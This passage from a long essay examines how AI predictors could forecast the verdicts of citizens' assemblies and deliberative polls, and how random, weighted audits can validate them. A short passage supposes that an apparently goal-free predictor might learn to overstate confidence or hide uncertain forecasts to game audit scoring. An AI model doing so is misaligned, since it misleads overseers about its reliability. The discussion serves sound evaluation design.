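which is 5 points too low but has the right majority. If it is right about only 60 percent of the supporters but 97.5 percent of everyone else, it is still right about 75 percent of people overall. Its forecast is now

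0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.37,

and it has the verdict wrong. Uneven errors are a realistic worry, because all six models in the Brazilian study were more accurate for left-leaning and university-educated volunteers than for others.

The volunteers made their choices alone at a computer, so the study shows only that a model can predict many people's current opinions from those of a few. Forecasting a deliberative poll this way would require training the model on answers people gave after deliberating. Many individual predictions would still be wrong, because people's answers shift a good deal between two surveys even when they don't deliberate in between.

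### Representatives, ratings and texts

A team at Google DeepMind has tested AI representatives in a group process. The company's researchers had earlier built a mediation system that helps small groups agree on a statement. Each member writes an opinion, the system drafts a statement, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. Members don't see each other's writing. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025) used records from 2,290 people in Britain to train language models to write the criticism a given person would have written, based on that person's opinion and the draft statement.

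The researchers argue that a representative doesn't have to copy a person's words, as long as the group reaches an outcome its members value as much as the one they would have reached themselves. This is close to Leike's preferred measure of success, whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones. The researchers replaced the criticisms from everyone in a group with model-written ones and let the mediation system write its revision. The members' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all when specially trained models wrote the criticisms, but it fell clearly when models without that training did.

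The researchers estimated agreement without going back to the participants. They used another component from the mediation project, a small language model that predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a given statement. The result therefore depends on that model's accuracy, and Jarrett and colleagues call for checks with real people. The representatives' task was also easy. The original opinions still came from the members themselves, and the mediation system tends to disregard unusual criticisms, so a poor imitation of one person did little harm.

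The rating predictor may be more useful for forecasting than the representatives. Members of a citizens' assembly vote on recommendations they helped write, so a model that could predict each member's reaction to a draft could estimate whether it would pass. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a similar tool for summaries. In the study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on an issue and then rated a summary of the discussion, for instance on how well it represented them. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to judge summaries as the participants did. They also found that summaries written by language models tend to under-represent minority views, so a model that drafts an assembly's probable report might leave out the same views.

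A system that predicts how people will rate proposals can help only once someone has drafted the proposals. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, recorded a three-day assembly of 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how to make the campus more sustainable. A language model found 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students turned these into 29 draft recommendations, of which 16 got the 80 percent support needed to pass. A forecaster who had the drafts would have had 29 yes-or-no questions to answer, but a week earlier would have had to guess what the drafts would be.

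The wording also changed between votes. On the second day, the students voted on whether to sell the university's fossil fuel investments, and on the third day, on whether to sell them within five years. One student went from agreeing to neutral after experts questioned whether it was feasible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a model to trace such changes after the event, not to forecast them, but such detailed records could help train a forecasting model.

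Most research on simulated opinion avoids this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, found that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any free text. Good results in the other 42 would help more with forecasting a deliberative poll than with forecasting an assembly.

### What ten-minute conversations can show

The most encouraging evidence comes from the DeliberationBench experiment. Hewitt and colleagues found that proposals that gained support when Americans chatted with an AI model tended to be the ones that had gained support in deliberative polls. If there were no relationship, a link this strong would appear about 2 percent of the time for the political proposals and 1 percent for those about chatbots. The six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, all influenced people in much the same way.

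This is only indirect evidence about prediction, because the experiment measured how AI models influence people. A model could be good at raising the arguments that change citizens' minds and still be unable to predict how many citizens will change their minds.

An organiser could turn the experiment into a forecasting method. A few hundred Canadians would chat with an AI model about the bookkeeping agent for ten minutes, and the organiser would add their average change of opinion to the result of the first survey. This would cost far less than a weekend with 400 people, because the organiser wouldn't have to pay for hotels.

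The correlation doesn't show that such forecasts would beat the baseline. Suppose deliberation raises average support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points out of 10, and chats raise it by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but a forecast that adds the chats' effect is wrong by 1 point each time, while a forecast of no change is wrong by at most 0.6. The organiser would first have to learn from past polls how much to shrink the chats' effect.

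The chats also predicted changes in disagreement poorly. The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by 0.10 or 0.11 in the chats. That rise was not clearly larger than in the control group, so it is safer to conclude only that the chats did not bring people's answers closer together. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, while the chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but did not test this. Someone who used the chats to forecast whether the two parties would move closer on an issue would probably have underestimated the effect of deliberation.

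### The missing test

A fair test of direct forecasting needs verdicts that the model cannot have read about. Researchers could use an older model whose training ended before a past panel reported, but it would be weaker than the models people would use today. They could also ask organisers for unpublished results. The cleanest approach is to forecast the verdict of a panel that has not yet met.

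Such a test need not cost much, because other people already pay for the panels. Meta and Stanford held a deliberative forum on AI every year from 2023 to 2025. Before the next one, a forecaster would need the briefing material, the final questions and the results of the first survey. An AI model could give a direct forecast for each question, and the researchers could add a simulated deliberation and a total of individual predictions. They would seal these three forecasts and a baseline forecast of no change, then score all four when the results came in. Human forecasters could enter too, since there seems to be no published record of how well people predict mini-publics either.

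One forum would produce dozens of scores. If it resembled Meta's 2023 forum, the most informative scores would come from the questions that divide countries, where the baseline did little better than chance. Even an excellent predictor would get some of these questions wrong, because a second panel might have decided them differently.

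## How often must the real process be run to validate a predictor?

Measuring how often a predictor misjudges real mini-publics requires *audits*, which simulations and surveys cannot replace. In an audit, organisers commit to a forecast, then convene a real mini-public on the same question and score the forecast against its verdict. Audits are expensive, and how many are needed depends on what the organisers want to learn.

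### Seal, draw, convene, score

Suppose a company has written 500 proxy questions about AI agents, each as precise as the Canadian fraud question, and can afford 25 panels. An audit programme would have four steps:

1. The predictor answers all 500 questions, and the organisers seal the answers. One way is to publish a hash, a short code computed from the file of forecasts. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a different code.
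2. The organisers draw 25 questions at random, using a source nobody controls, such as the numbers in a state lottery.
3. They convene a panel on every question drawn, and keep the forecasts from the participants and from everyone who prepares the panel.
4. They open the forecasts and score them.

The organisers would use only 25 of the 500 briefing booklets, so they could give the predictor a one-page outline of each instead of writing them all in full. This would make the forecasts somewhat more uncertain.

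Drawing the audit questions at random after the forecasts are sealed prevents cheating. A company that knew the 25 questions beforehand could use far more computing time on them than on the other 475, or secretly run small panels of its own. An organiser who chose questions after reading the forecasts could pick the safest ones to help the company, or the oddest ones to embarrass it. Under the scheme above, every forecast had the same 5 percent chance of an audit when the predictor made it, so the 25 scores are a fair sample of the 500. They can't establish how accurate the predictor is on questions outside the pool.

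The organisers also have to hold every panel they draw. If they cancel three because the topics have become controversial, and controversial topics are the hardest to predict, the other 22 will make the predictor look better than it is.

Forecasts don't all need the same chance of being audited. Organisers may want more audits of close questions, where mistakes are more likely. Suppose 400 of 500 forecasts are routine and would average a Brier score of 0.05 if every panel met, while the other 100 are close and would average 0.25. The true average is 0.09. If the organisers audit 10 routine questions and 15 close ones, the plain average of the 25 scores will be about 0.17, because close questions make up a fifth of the pool but three fifths of the audits.

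Dividing each score by its question's chance of an audit removes this bias. Write sᵢ for the score on question i, πᵢ for its chance of an audit and N for the number of forecasts. The estimate is

(1/N) × Σ sᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the audited questions. Question i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds sᵢ/πᵢ, so on average it adds πᵢ × sᵢ/πᵢ = sᵢ, the same as if every panel met. In the example, a routine question has a 1 in 40 chance, so its score counts 40 times. A close one has a 15 in 100 chance and counts 6.7 times. The routine audits then contribute about 20 and the close ones about 25, and 45/500 gives back 0.09.

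Weighting cannot correct for leaving out a question that had no chance of an audit, because its score never enters the sum. Very small chances are also a problem, because a question with a 1 in 400 chance would count 400 times if selected, and a single bad forecast could outweigh all the others.

### How many audits without a miss?

The simplest measure is how often the predictor picks the wrong side. Ten audits without a miss sound impressive, but a predictor that is wrong on a quarter of all questions would manage this almost 6 percent of the time. The highest error rate e that n clean audits leave plausible, at 95 percent confidence, solves

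(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

With ten audits, e is 26 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes 59 audits, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The table also covers one or two misses by the predictor.

| To show an error rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 14 audits | 22 | 30 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A predictor that picks the wrong side only 2 percent of the time would probably fail the 59-audit test, because it has about a 30 percent chance of getting through all 59 without a miss. If the pool contains many close questions, the random selection of panel members would by itself keep any predictor's error rate above 5 percent, so the organisers should first work out how often two real panels would disagree.

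### What that would cost

The cost of a citizens' assembly ranges from about $26,000 for a small local one in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France, according to DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, *Before the assembly*. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that an assembly in Petaluma, California, which met for five weekends to discuss a land-use dispute, cost $450,000. Another in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a city budget of $150,000, but private money, help from nonprofits and volunteered staff time brought its total value close to $500,000.

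At Petaluma's price, ten audits would cost $4.5 million and 59 would cost about $27 million. At the Brazilian price, 59 would cost about $1.5 million, but a small local assembly may be a poor substitute for the panel whose outcome is being predicted. Involve's *Frequently asked questions* puts the cost of recruiting and rewarding participants alone at £20,000 to £30,000 for a 32-hour local assembly of about 50 people in Britain.

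Each audit can also take months. According to DemocracyNext, selecting members by lottery can take two months, and the deliberation needs at least four full days, often spread over several months. An organiser who wanted 59 such audits within a year would have to start more than one a week. Testing a predictor on panels that others are already paying for avoids most of these problems, but those people also chose the questions, so the questions aren't a random sample of the ones the predictor will have to answer.

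### Points instead of winners

Organisers can learn more from each audit by scoring the predicted vote share and not just the winning side. The gain is large when they want to show that a predictor beats a baseline forecast. Suppose that results across the pool follow a bell curve centred on 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the baseline copies the first survey, and that errors have a standard deviation of 6 points for the predictor and 8 for the baseline, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The predictor would then pick the right side about 87 percent of the time and the baseline about 82 percent.

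To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need around 600 audits if they recorded only which side won. If they recorded the errors in points, about 75 would be enough. With a much better predictor, whose errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, they would need only about 16. The number of audits needed therefore depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy, which the organisers don't know when they set the budget.

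### Sixty-five questions are not sixty-five audits

Another way to save money is to ask each panel many questions. For the 2019 American poll, one briefing booklet covered five issues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. But a predictor's errors on those questions are likely to be related. If the sample contains unusually open-minded people, or the moderators are unusually good, the predictor may underestimate how much opinion changes on both immigration and health care.

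Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If k questions come from events with m questions each, and the errors on two questions from the same event have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

k / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hewitt and colleagues pooled 65 proposals from four deliberative polls, an average of 16.25 per poll. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is about 5.6, and the 65 proposals are worth about 12. The real figure would be lower, because 34 of them came from one forum on chatbots. If the other 31 were spread evenly over the remaining three polls, the whole set would be worth about nine.

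Adding questions to the same event soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of questions provides more than 3.3 would. Holding more panels with a few questions each is better. About 26 panels with five questions each would provide roughly as much information as 59 panels with one, and at Petaluma's price would cost $12 million instead of $27 million.

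This saving holds only if a panel can handle five questions properly. Participants who spend a fifth of the weekend on each topic may reach different conclusions from a panel that spends the whole weekend on one, so forecasters have to specify which kind of panel they are predicting. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. An audit programme could estimate it from its own results, but only after holding quite a few panels.

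### Correcting an average with a few audits

Sometimes the company wants an average, such as the average support across all 500 situations for an agent acting against its user's wishes. It could average the 500 forecasts, but they may all be too high. It could instead average only the 25 real verdicts, but 25 is a small sample.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the forecasts with the audits. The estimate is the average of all the forecasts minus the average error in the audits, where the error is the forecast minus the verdict. If the 500 forecasts average 52 percent and the 25 audited forecasts were 3 points too high on average, the estimate is 49 percent. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

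The benefit is greater precision. With n audits and N forecasts, the standard error of the estimate is

√(σ²(error)/n + σ²(forecast)/N),

where σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 14 points across questions, the real verdicts have one of 15, and the errors have one of 6. The 25 verdicts alone give a standard error of 15/√25 = 3.0 points. The combined method gives √(36/25 + 196/500), or about 1.35. The company would need about 123 audits to get this precision without the forecasts.

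The method works for any predictor, as long as the audits are a random sample and the predictor did not train on them. A bad predictor widens the range of uncertainty around the estimate but does not bias it.

The correction removes the average error, but it can make a single forecast worse. In the example, the forecast for the Canadian fraud panel was 54 percent. Subtracting the average error of 3 points gives 51, but because errors vary by 6 points, the verdict could easily be anywhere from 39 to 63. The panel's actual verdict was 57, so the original forecast was 3 points too low and the corrected one would have been 6 points too low.

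A predictor can also be right on average and still mislead. Suppose it overestimates support for intervention by 5 points on fraud questions and underestimates it by 5 points on privacy questions. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the average, but any comparison between fraud and privacy is wrong by 10 points. To correct the comparison, the organisers would need enough audits of both kinds of question.

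### Smaller gains in practice

Real experiments have found much smaller gains than the fivefold one in this example. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that mixes real participants with simulated ones. One study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a language model. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. In another study, which used two large social surveys and 100 human responses as the standard, the gain was at most 14 percent.

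Those studies predicted individual answers, which vary a great deal in ways no model can predict. A panel's total averages out much of that variation, so forecasts of totals might help more. Nobody has tested this with deliberating panels, and an organiser shouldn't plan on cutting four fifths of the audits until she has seen how large the forecast errors are.

Hullman and colleagues contrast this kind of statistical correction with a common shortcut, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it without correction in another. They argue that this shortcut cannot rule out systematic bias, even when the model is usually right. They cite a simulation in which a model's mistakes were related to what the researchers wanted to measure. The model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained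 the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

With a poor predictor, the basic correction can be worse than using the audits alone. If the forecasts in the 500-question example had a correlation of 0.3 with the verdicts, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the standard error would rise from 3.0 to 3.5. *PPI++* (2023) refines the correction by giving the forecasts less weight when they are less informative. According to its abstract, the results always improve on using the labelled data alone.

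That promise holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated exactly what happens in small ones. The method has to use the audits to estimate how good the forecasts are, and with few audits this estimate is itself unreliable. For data that follow a bell curve, the refinement helps only if the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is above

1/√(n − 2).

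With ten audits, the correlation must exceed 0.35, and with 25 it must exceed 0.21. A predictor worth using should easily exceed these thresholds, but a handful of audits can't establish that it does, so the organisers have to assume it.

Using the same audits twice is more dangerous. If developers trained the predictor on the 25 verdicts and then measured its errors on the same 25, the errors would look deceptively small. In simulations described in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), reusing the data this way with a tenth of the cases labelled produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only about 58 percent of the time. The standard solution is to split the audits, train on one part and measure errors on the other, then swap the parts.

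Verdicts are also more useful for correcting a predictor than for training it, at least in surveys. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compared ways to divide a fixed number of human answers between training and correction, and found that most should go to correction. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict which questions the model's errors will be hardest to correct on, so a researcher can decide where to collect more human answers without running a pilot. An organiser could plan audits the same way, provided she weights the scores to account for some questions being more likely to be audited than others.

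### Cheaper checks

A jury of 17 costs less than a panel of 400, but chance alone gives its result a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so one jury is almost useless for judging one forecast. Many juries together can still measure a predictor's average error, because the chance errors average out. In the 500-question example, about 120 juries of 17 would measure it as precisely as 25 panels of 400, with about 2,000 participants instead of 10,000. Whether this saves money depends on how the cost of participants compares with the cost of preparing materials and witnesses, which the organisers would have to do 120 times instead of 25.

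A systematic difference between juries and panels would not average out over many juries. If the pressure to agree makes juries 5 points more favourable to reporting fraud on average, a predictor that is accurate for panels will appear to be off by 5 points when tested against 120 juries.

Holding the panel online saves on travel and hotels. Stanford's 2021 poll on climate and energy used the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's online platform, so an online weekend is a full audit of forecasts that specify one. A one-hour online session is only a partial check. In New Haven, for example, opinion on tax sharing moved only after discussion, so a short session with just a booklet would have seemed to confirm a forecast of no change that the full weekend would have refuted.

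Short sessions can still be useful if the organisers treat them as another way to predict what a full panel would conclude. They could hold short sessions on 100 questions and full panels on a random 20 of those, then correct the average session result by the average gap between session and panel. This would give a good estimate of the average panel result across all 100 questions from only 20 full panels if the gap is fairly constant, but the sessions add little if it varies a lot from question to question.

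### Scoring forecasts without a verdict

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without outcomes, for questions that nobody can ever settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. Skilled forecasters are divided into two groups, and each person is rewarded for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

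They tested the idea on questions with checkable answers, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Each of the 1,284 participants could win a prize in one of three ways: for forecasts close to the real outcome, for forecasts close to those of a panel of proven forecasters, or by lottery regardless of accuracy. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting reality, and both worked better than having no incentive for accuracy. On a second measure, which also scored participants' uncertainty ranges, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting reality.

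Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed. The participants were predicting what experts would say, rather than what a group of equals would say, and probably assumed that the experts would be close to the truth. The experts were competing to be accurate about real outcomes.

Karger and colleagues admit that their method is "not knave-proof". Forecasters might all give the same lazy answer, since they win as long as they agree. Someone with private information has a reason to leave it out if the other group is unlikely to have it. Friends in different groups could also coordinate. The proposed safeguards include large teams, anonymity and forecasters with a reputation to protect.

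Agreement among AI predictors is especially weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In the Shin-Kori simulations, the median of the six models' final shares for resuming construction was 43.6 percent, far below the real 59.2 percent. If each model had been scored by its closeness to the median of the others, the most accurate model would have ranked fourth, and a seventh predictor that gave exactly the right answer would have ranked last.

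Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using a market's final forecast as a substitute for the truth, because the final forecaster has seen the most information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organisers pay the last few forecasters a flat fee, and pay everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one.

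Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Forecasters also earn nothing if they all report the same number, so they have no incentive to agree on one. But the proof assumes that the forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent of the others' evidence, given the truth. Six language models that have read the same news articles don't meet the last condition.

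Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. In one experiment, online workers earned more when their reports matched, and they quickly learned to coordinate on false ones. A control group on fixed pay reported more honestly. Lehmann recommends ordinary proper scoring whenever the truth is available, and notes that it still works if only some forecasts are checked. A forecaster who doesn't know which questions will go to a panel does best by being honest on all of them. The organiser of a mini-public can use proper scoring, because she can always obtain a verdict if she is willing to pay for it. She could still give questions a higher chance of going to a panel when predictors disagree about them.

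### When the forecast decides what gets tested

A problem arises if the forecasts affect which questions go to a panel. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The company will choose whichever looks better, and will pay the last expert for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. This expert agrees with the forecast for wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance.

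If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she claims that wind will certainly fail but is honest about solar, the company picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. She isn't penalized for lying about wind because the company will never find out how wind would have done. So she profits from steering the company to the worse option, even though the scoring rule is proper.

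An audit programme could create the same incentive. Suppose the organisers audit 15 percent of forecasts near 0.5 and 2.5 percent of confident ones. A predictor whose actual estimate is 0.5 has an expected Brier score, if audited, of 0.25 when it reports 0.5 and 0.45 when it reports 0.95. But the confident forecast is six times less likely to be audited, so if unaudited questions count as zero, the expected penalty per question is 0.038 for reporting 0.5 and 0.011 for reporting 0.95.

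Dividing the score by the chance of an audit removes this incentive. The expected penalties return to 0.25 and 0.45, so honesty is again the better strategy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the same division to markets that guide decisions, and shows that a forecaster can then expect the same payoff as if the organisers tested every option. The method works only if every option has some chance of being tested, which Chen and colleagues prove is necessary for rewarding honest forecasts of every option. A company that always follows the best forecast, and sees only the result of that choice, cannot meet this condition.

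Chen and colleagues also suggest a method for decision-makers who don't want to randomise, which is to ask one expert to recommend an option and reward her according to how well it turns out. This can give her a reason to recommend the best option, but it doesn't reveal what she thinks of the others. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further possibilities, such as compensating experts who would lose from a decision, or scoring them on an outcome that the decision does not affect. None of these methods suits an organiser who needs reliable forecasts for all 500 questions, so random audits are the better choice.

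### Measuring a predictor or motivating it

Audits can give a forecaster an incentive to be honest and can measure how often the forecaster is wrong, but these purposes require different numbers of panels. A few audits can be enough for the incentive. A human forecaster who faces a 1 in 20 chance of an audit on each question, with 20 times the usual reward if it happens, has the same expected reward for honesty as if every question went to a panel. Measuring the error rate takes more audits, however large the rewards. After ten audits that find no errors, an error rate of 26 percent is still plausible.

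A predictor with no goals of its own, the kind Bengio and colleagues propose, only needs its accuracy measured. It has no incentive to raise its score by hiding uncertain forecasts from the auditors or guessing what other predictors will say. But the people around it may have an incentive to interfere. For example, a company that sells the predictor would like it to pass, and could choose easy questions or withdraw a forecast that looks bad. Sealing the forecasts and drawing the questions at random are therefore still necessary.

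The developers may also be wrong that the system has no goals. If it does respond to rewards, an audit rule that favours confident answers could train it to overstate its confidence. Weighting the scores avoids this and requires no extra work, since organisers who audit some questions more than others need the same weights to measure the average error.

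## When does a good record on past questions fail to cover the next one?

A company whose predictor has had no misses in 59 audits will want to use it on questions outside the 500-question audit pool. The audit results are weak evidence about a new forecast if the question is on a subject that no panel has ever discussed. They are also weak evidence if the question looks like an audited one but public opinion has since moved, someone has tuned the wording, or newspapers have printed the forecast. The same is true if the company has trained an AI agent to do whatever the predictor rates highly.

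### Unfamiliar questions

Some of the most important questions about AI are very unlike the ones panels have answered so far. One is how much risk of catastrophe to accept in training a more capable system. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly on how fast AI development should go. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, and its members would reflect the diversity of humanity. Landemore and Tang argue that rival companies and countries will slow down together only if there is a witness they all find credible.

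A good record on Canadian panels about bookkeeping would be weak evidence that the predictor could forecast this assembly's verdict. Most members would come from countries where nobody had tested the predictor. They would also have to weigh probabilities that experts disagree about, so the verdict might depend mainly on which experts they trusted. The fraud question is easier in this respect, because most people already have views on cheating and on loyalty to an employer.

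Another unfamiliar question is what people owe to digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what proportion of citizens would believe such minds should have basic protection from harm. The median of the 50 answers was 50 percent, and the middle half spanned 33.5 points. Some of the disagreement is probably about how the technology will develop, which a panel's briefing would settle.

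Public opinion is already divided on whether AI systems can be conscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a national survey in which one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) suggests that some people may form emotional bonds with AI systems and conclude that they are conscious, while others find the idea absurd. A predictor trained before such bonds were common would have few examples of how people who have them deliberate.

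Organisers may also have to change the format. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that considered an imaginary AI system for allocating electricity during a shortage. The researchers supported the discussion with speculative fiction and AI-generated images. Jurors may need this kind of help, but audits of ordinary panels don't show how much a story or a picture affects the verdict.

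Separating the science from the value judgement can make a technical question more manageable. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that experts assess the evidence that a being is sentient, and that the public then decides which precautions are proportionate. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on this proposal, objects that it doesn't sufficiently account for the values in the science itself. For example, experts who demand very strong evidence before they call a system possibly sentient have already made part of the public's decision. A forecaster would need to see the experts' summary, and would still have no record of how panels react to summaries like it.

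Research on simulated survey respondents suggests that accuracy does not carry over well from one subject to another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared many ways of setting up such simulations. One set-up, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, best reproduced the relationships among answers to an American election survey. But it did worse than nearly three quarters of the alternatives at reproducing the relationship between two psychological scales. The psychological data came from only 85 people, so part of this drop may be noise.

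An organiser can estimate in advance how much accuracy a predictor loses on new topics by holding back whole topics from training. For instance, she could train it on verdicts about everything except medicine, then test it on medicine. Suppose that on new topics it gives the side it favours a probability of 0.84 but is right only 60 percent of the time. Its expected Brier score is then 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 to every question. It should give less confident forecasts on such topics, or none. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues designed in 2026 can return "noprediction" instead of a probability, which can trigger a safe fallback.

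Abstaining at the right times requires some way to predict where the errors will be. Gong and colleagues found that a statistical model could partly predict how accurate an AI system's direct estimate of public opinion would be, using only the question's text and the group's demographics. When the AI system role-played individual citizens instead, the model's predictions were worse than assuming average accuracy. The successful predictions were for questions from a single survey, so the method may not work on a completely new subject.

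A predictor that is allowed to abstain could also get an excellent score by answering only the 100 easiest of 500 questions, and it would be of little use. The organisers should therefore publish how often it abstains and send some of the skipped questions to real panels.

Some questions cannot be put to a panel. For example, a company may have to decide within days whether to continue a training run whose details are secret. It could ask a panel a more general question beforehand, such as what chance of a serious accident would be acceptable in return for faster medical research. The panel's answer would be real rather than predicted, but someone would still have to judge whether it applies to the secret case.

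### Changes in facts and opinions

When Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench, they left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last deliberative poll. As a result, they included some recent questions that mattered less to public debate. They expected many of the questions they kept to need new polls soon as well.

A verdict can go out of date even if nobody's values change. Suppose new research shows that AI agents often mistake honest errors for fraud. A 2029 Canadian panel might then reject the reporting that a 2027 panel had supported, simply because its booklet contained different facts.

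The uncertainty of a forecast should therefore grow with its age. Suppose the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points when the forecast is new, and opinion on a typical question shifts by about 4 points a year, with each year's change independent of the last. After four years, the standard deviation is

√(6² + 4 × 4²) = 10 points.

The audit record also goes out of date. If the 59 audits were spread evenly over three years, only about 20 are from the last year. With no misses in 20 audits, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for all 59. Organisers have to choose between a large record that is partly out of date and a small one that is current.

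Giving each forecast an expiry date and spreading the audits over time both help. Repeating a survey is also a cheap way to detect changes in opinion. For example, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans about sentient AI once in 2021 and twice in 2023. A large shift in the results is a good reason to convene new panels. But stable results don't prove that deliberated opinion is stable, because a panel may read about new research that most survey respondents haven't heard of.

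The predictor may also change. If the company replaces the underlying language model, the audit record covers only the old version. Running the new version on the old questions isn't a fair test if its training data includes the verdicts.

### Choosing the wording

Convening a panel costs so much that an organiser can usually try only one wording. A predictor can forecast results for a thousand versions of the same question in an afternoon, and its user can publish the version with the most convenient result. The table gives invented forecasts for small changes to the Canadian fraud question.

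| Change to the question | Predicted support for reporting (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| "notify the authorities" instead of "report to the authorities" | 57 |
| "one of its suppliers" instead of "a supplier" | 53 |
| The answers in reverse order | 51 |
| "short-changing" instead of "cheating" | 48 |
| "family firm" instead of "small company" | 47 |

None of these changes looks like a trick, but a company that wants its agents to stay silent could use the last version to announce that most Canadians would not favour reporting, and a campaign against fraud could use the second to announce the opposite. The predictor might be right about all six, since real panels can also react to wording, as they did in Meta's forum on chatbots.

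The search can be short. Suppose harmless-looking variants of a question give forecasts centred on 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Someone who tries ten variants has an 82 percent chance of finding at least one forecast below 50 percent. With a thousand, the lowest forecast would typically be about 41 percent and the highest about 67. Sealing the forecast doesn't prevent this, because the user can finish searching before choosing which question to register.

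The user can also search through the predictor's settings for a flattering result. Cummins repeated a well-known simulation of American survey respondents with 66 set-ups that varied the model, prompt style, background information and randomness of the answers. Among the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study. All the choices were defensible in principle, so a reader who saw only one result could not tell whether the researcher had picked it because it looked good.

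Cummins recommends that researchers register their purpose and measure of success beforehand, publish the results of every plausible set-up, and choose a set-up on one part of the human data before testing it on another. The last step needs a lot of data. When he tried it on the sample of 85 people, the best set-up estimated a correlation almost perfectly in one half and was off by 0.38 in the other. An organiser who picks the best of many set-ups using 25 audits could be misled in the same way.

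Organisers could require every question to follow a fixed template, such as two sentences on the situation followed by "What should it do?" They could also choose question writers who have no stake in the answer and can't see the forecasts. The predictor's operator could publish a log of every query, which would expose anyone who had tried many versions of a question.

A template can still be slanted, in which case it slants every question. Agreeing on several wordings beforehand and reporting the forecast for each is therefore safer. For the six wordings in the table, the result would be "47 to 57 percent, with a majority in four of six". The company could see from this that its question is too close for the forecast to settle.

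Auditors can check whether the differences are real by giving half the panel one wording and half another. With 200 people in each half, the difference between the two halves' results has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so one panel would reliably detect only large effects.

### Forecasts that change the verdict

Publishing a forecast may lead members to follow the expected majority, campaigners on the predicted losing side to work harder, and organisers to rewrite the booklet or cancel the panel. In the earlier example, publishing a probability q made the chance of a majority 0.54 + 0.4q, so only a forecast of 0.90 was still accurate once published. If people react more strongly, several forecasts can be accurate in this way.

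Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability of p, the actual probability becomes

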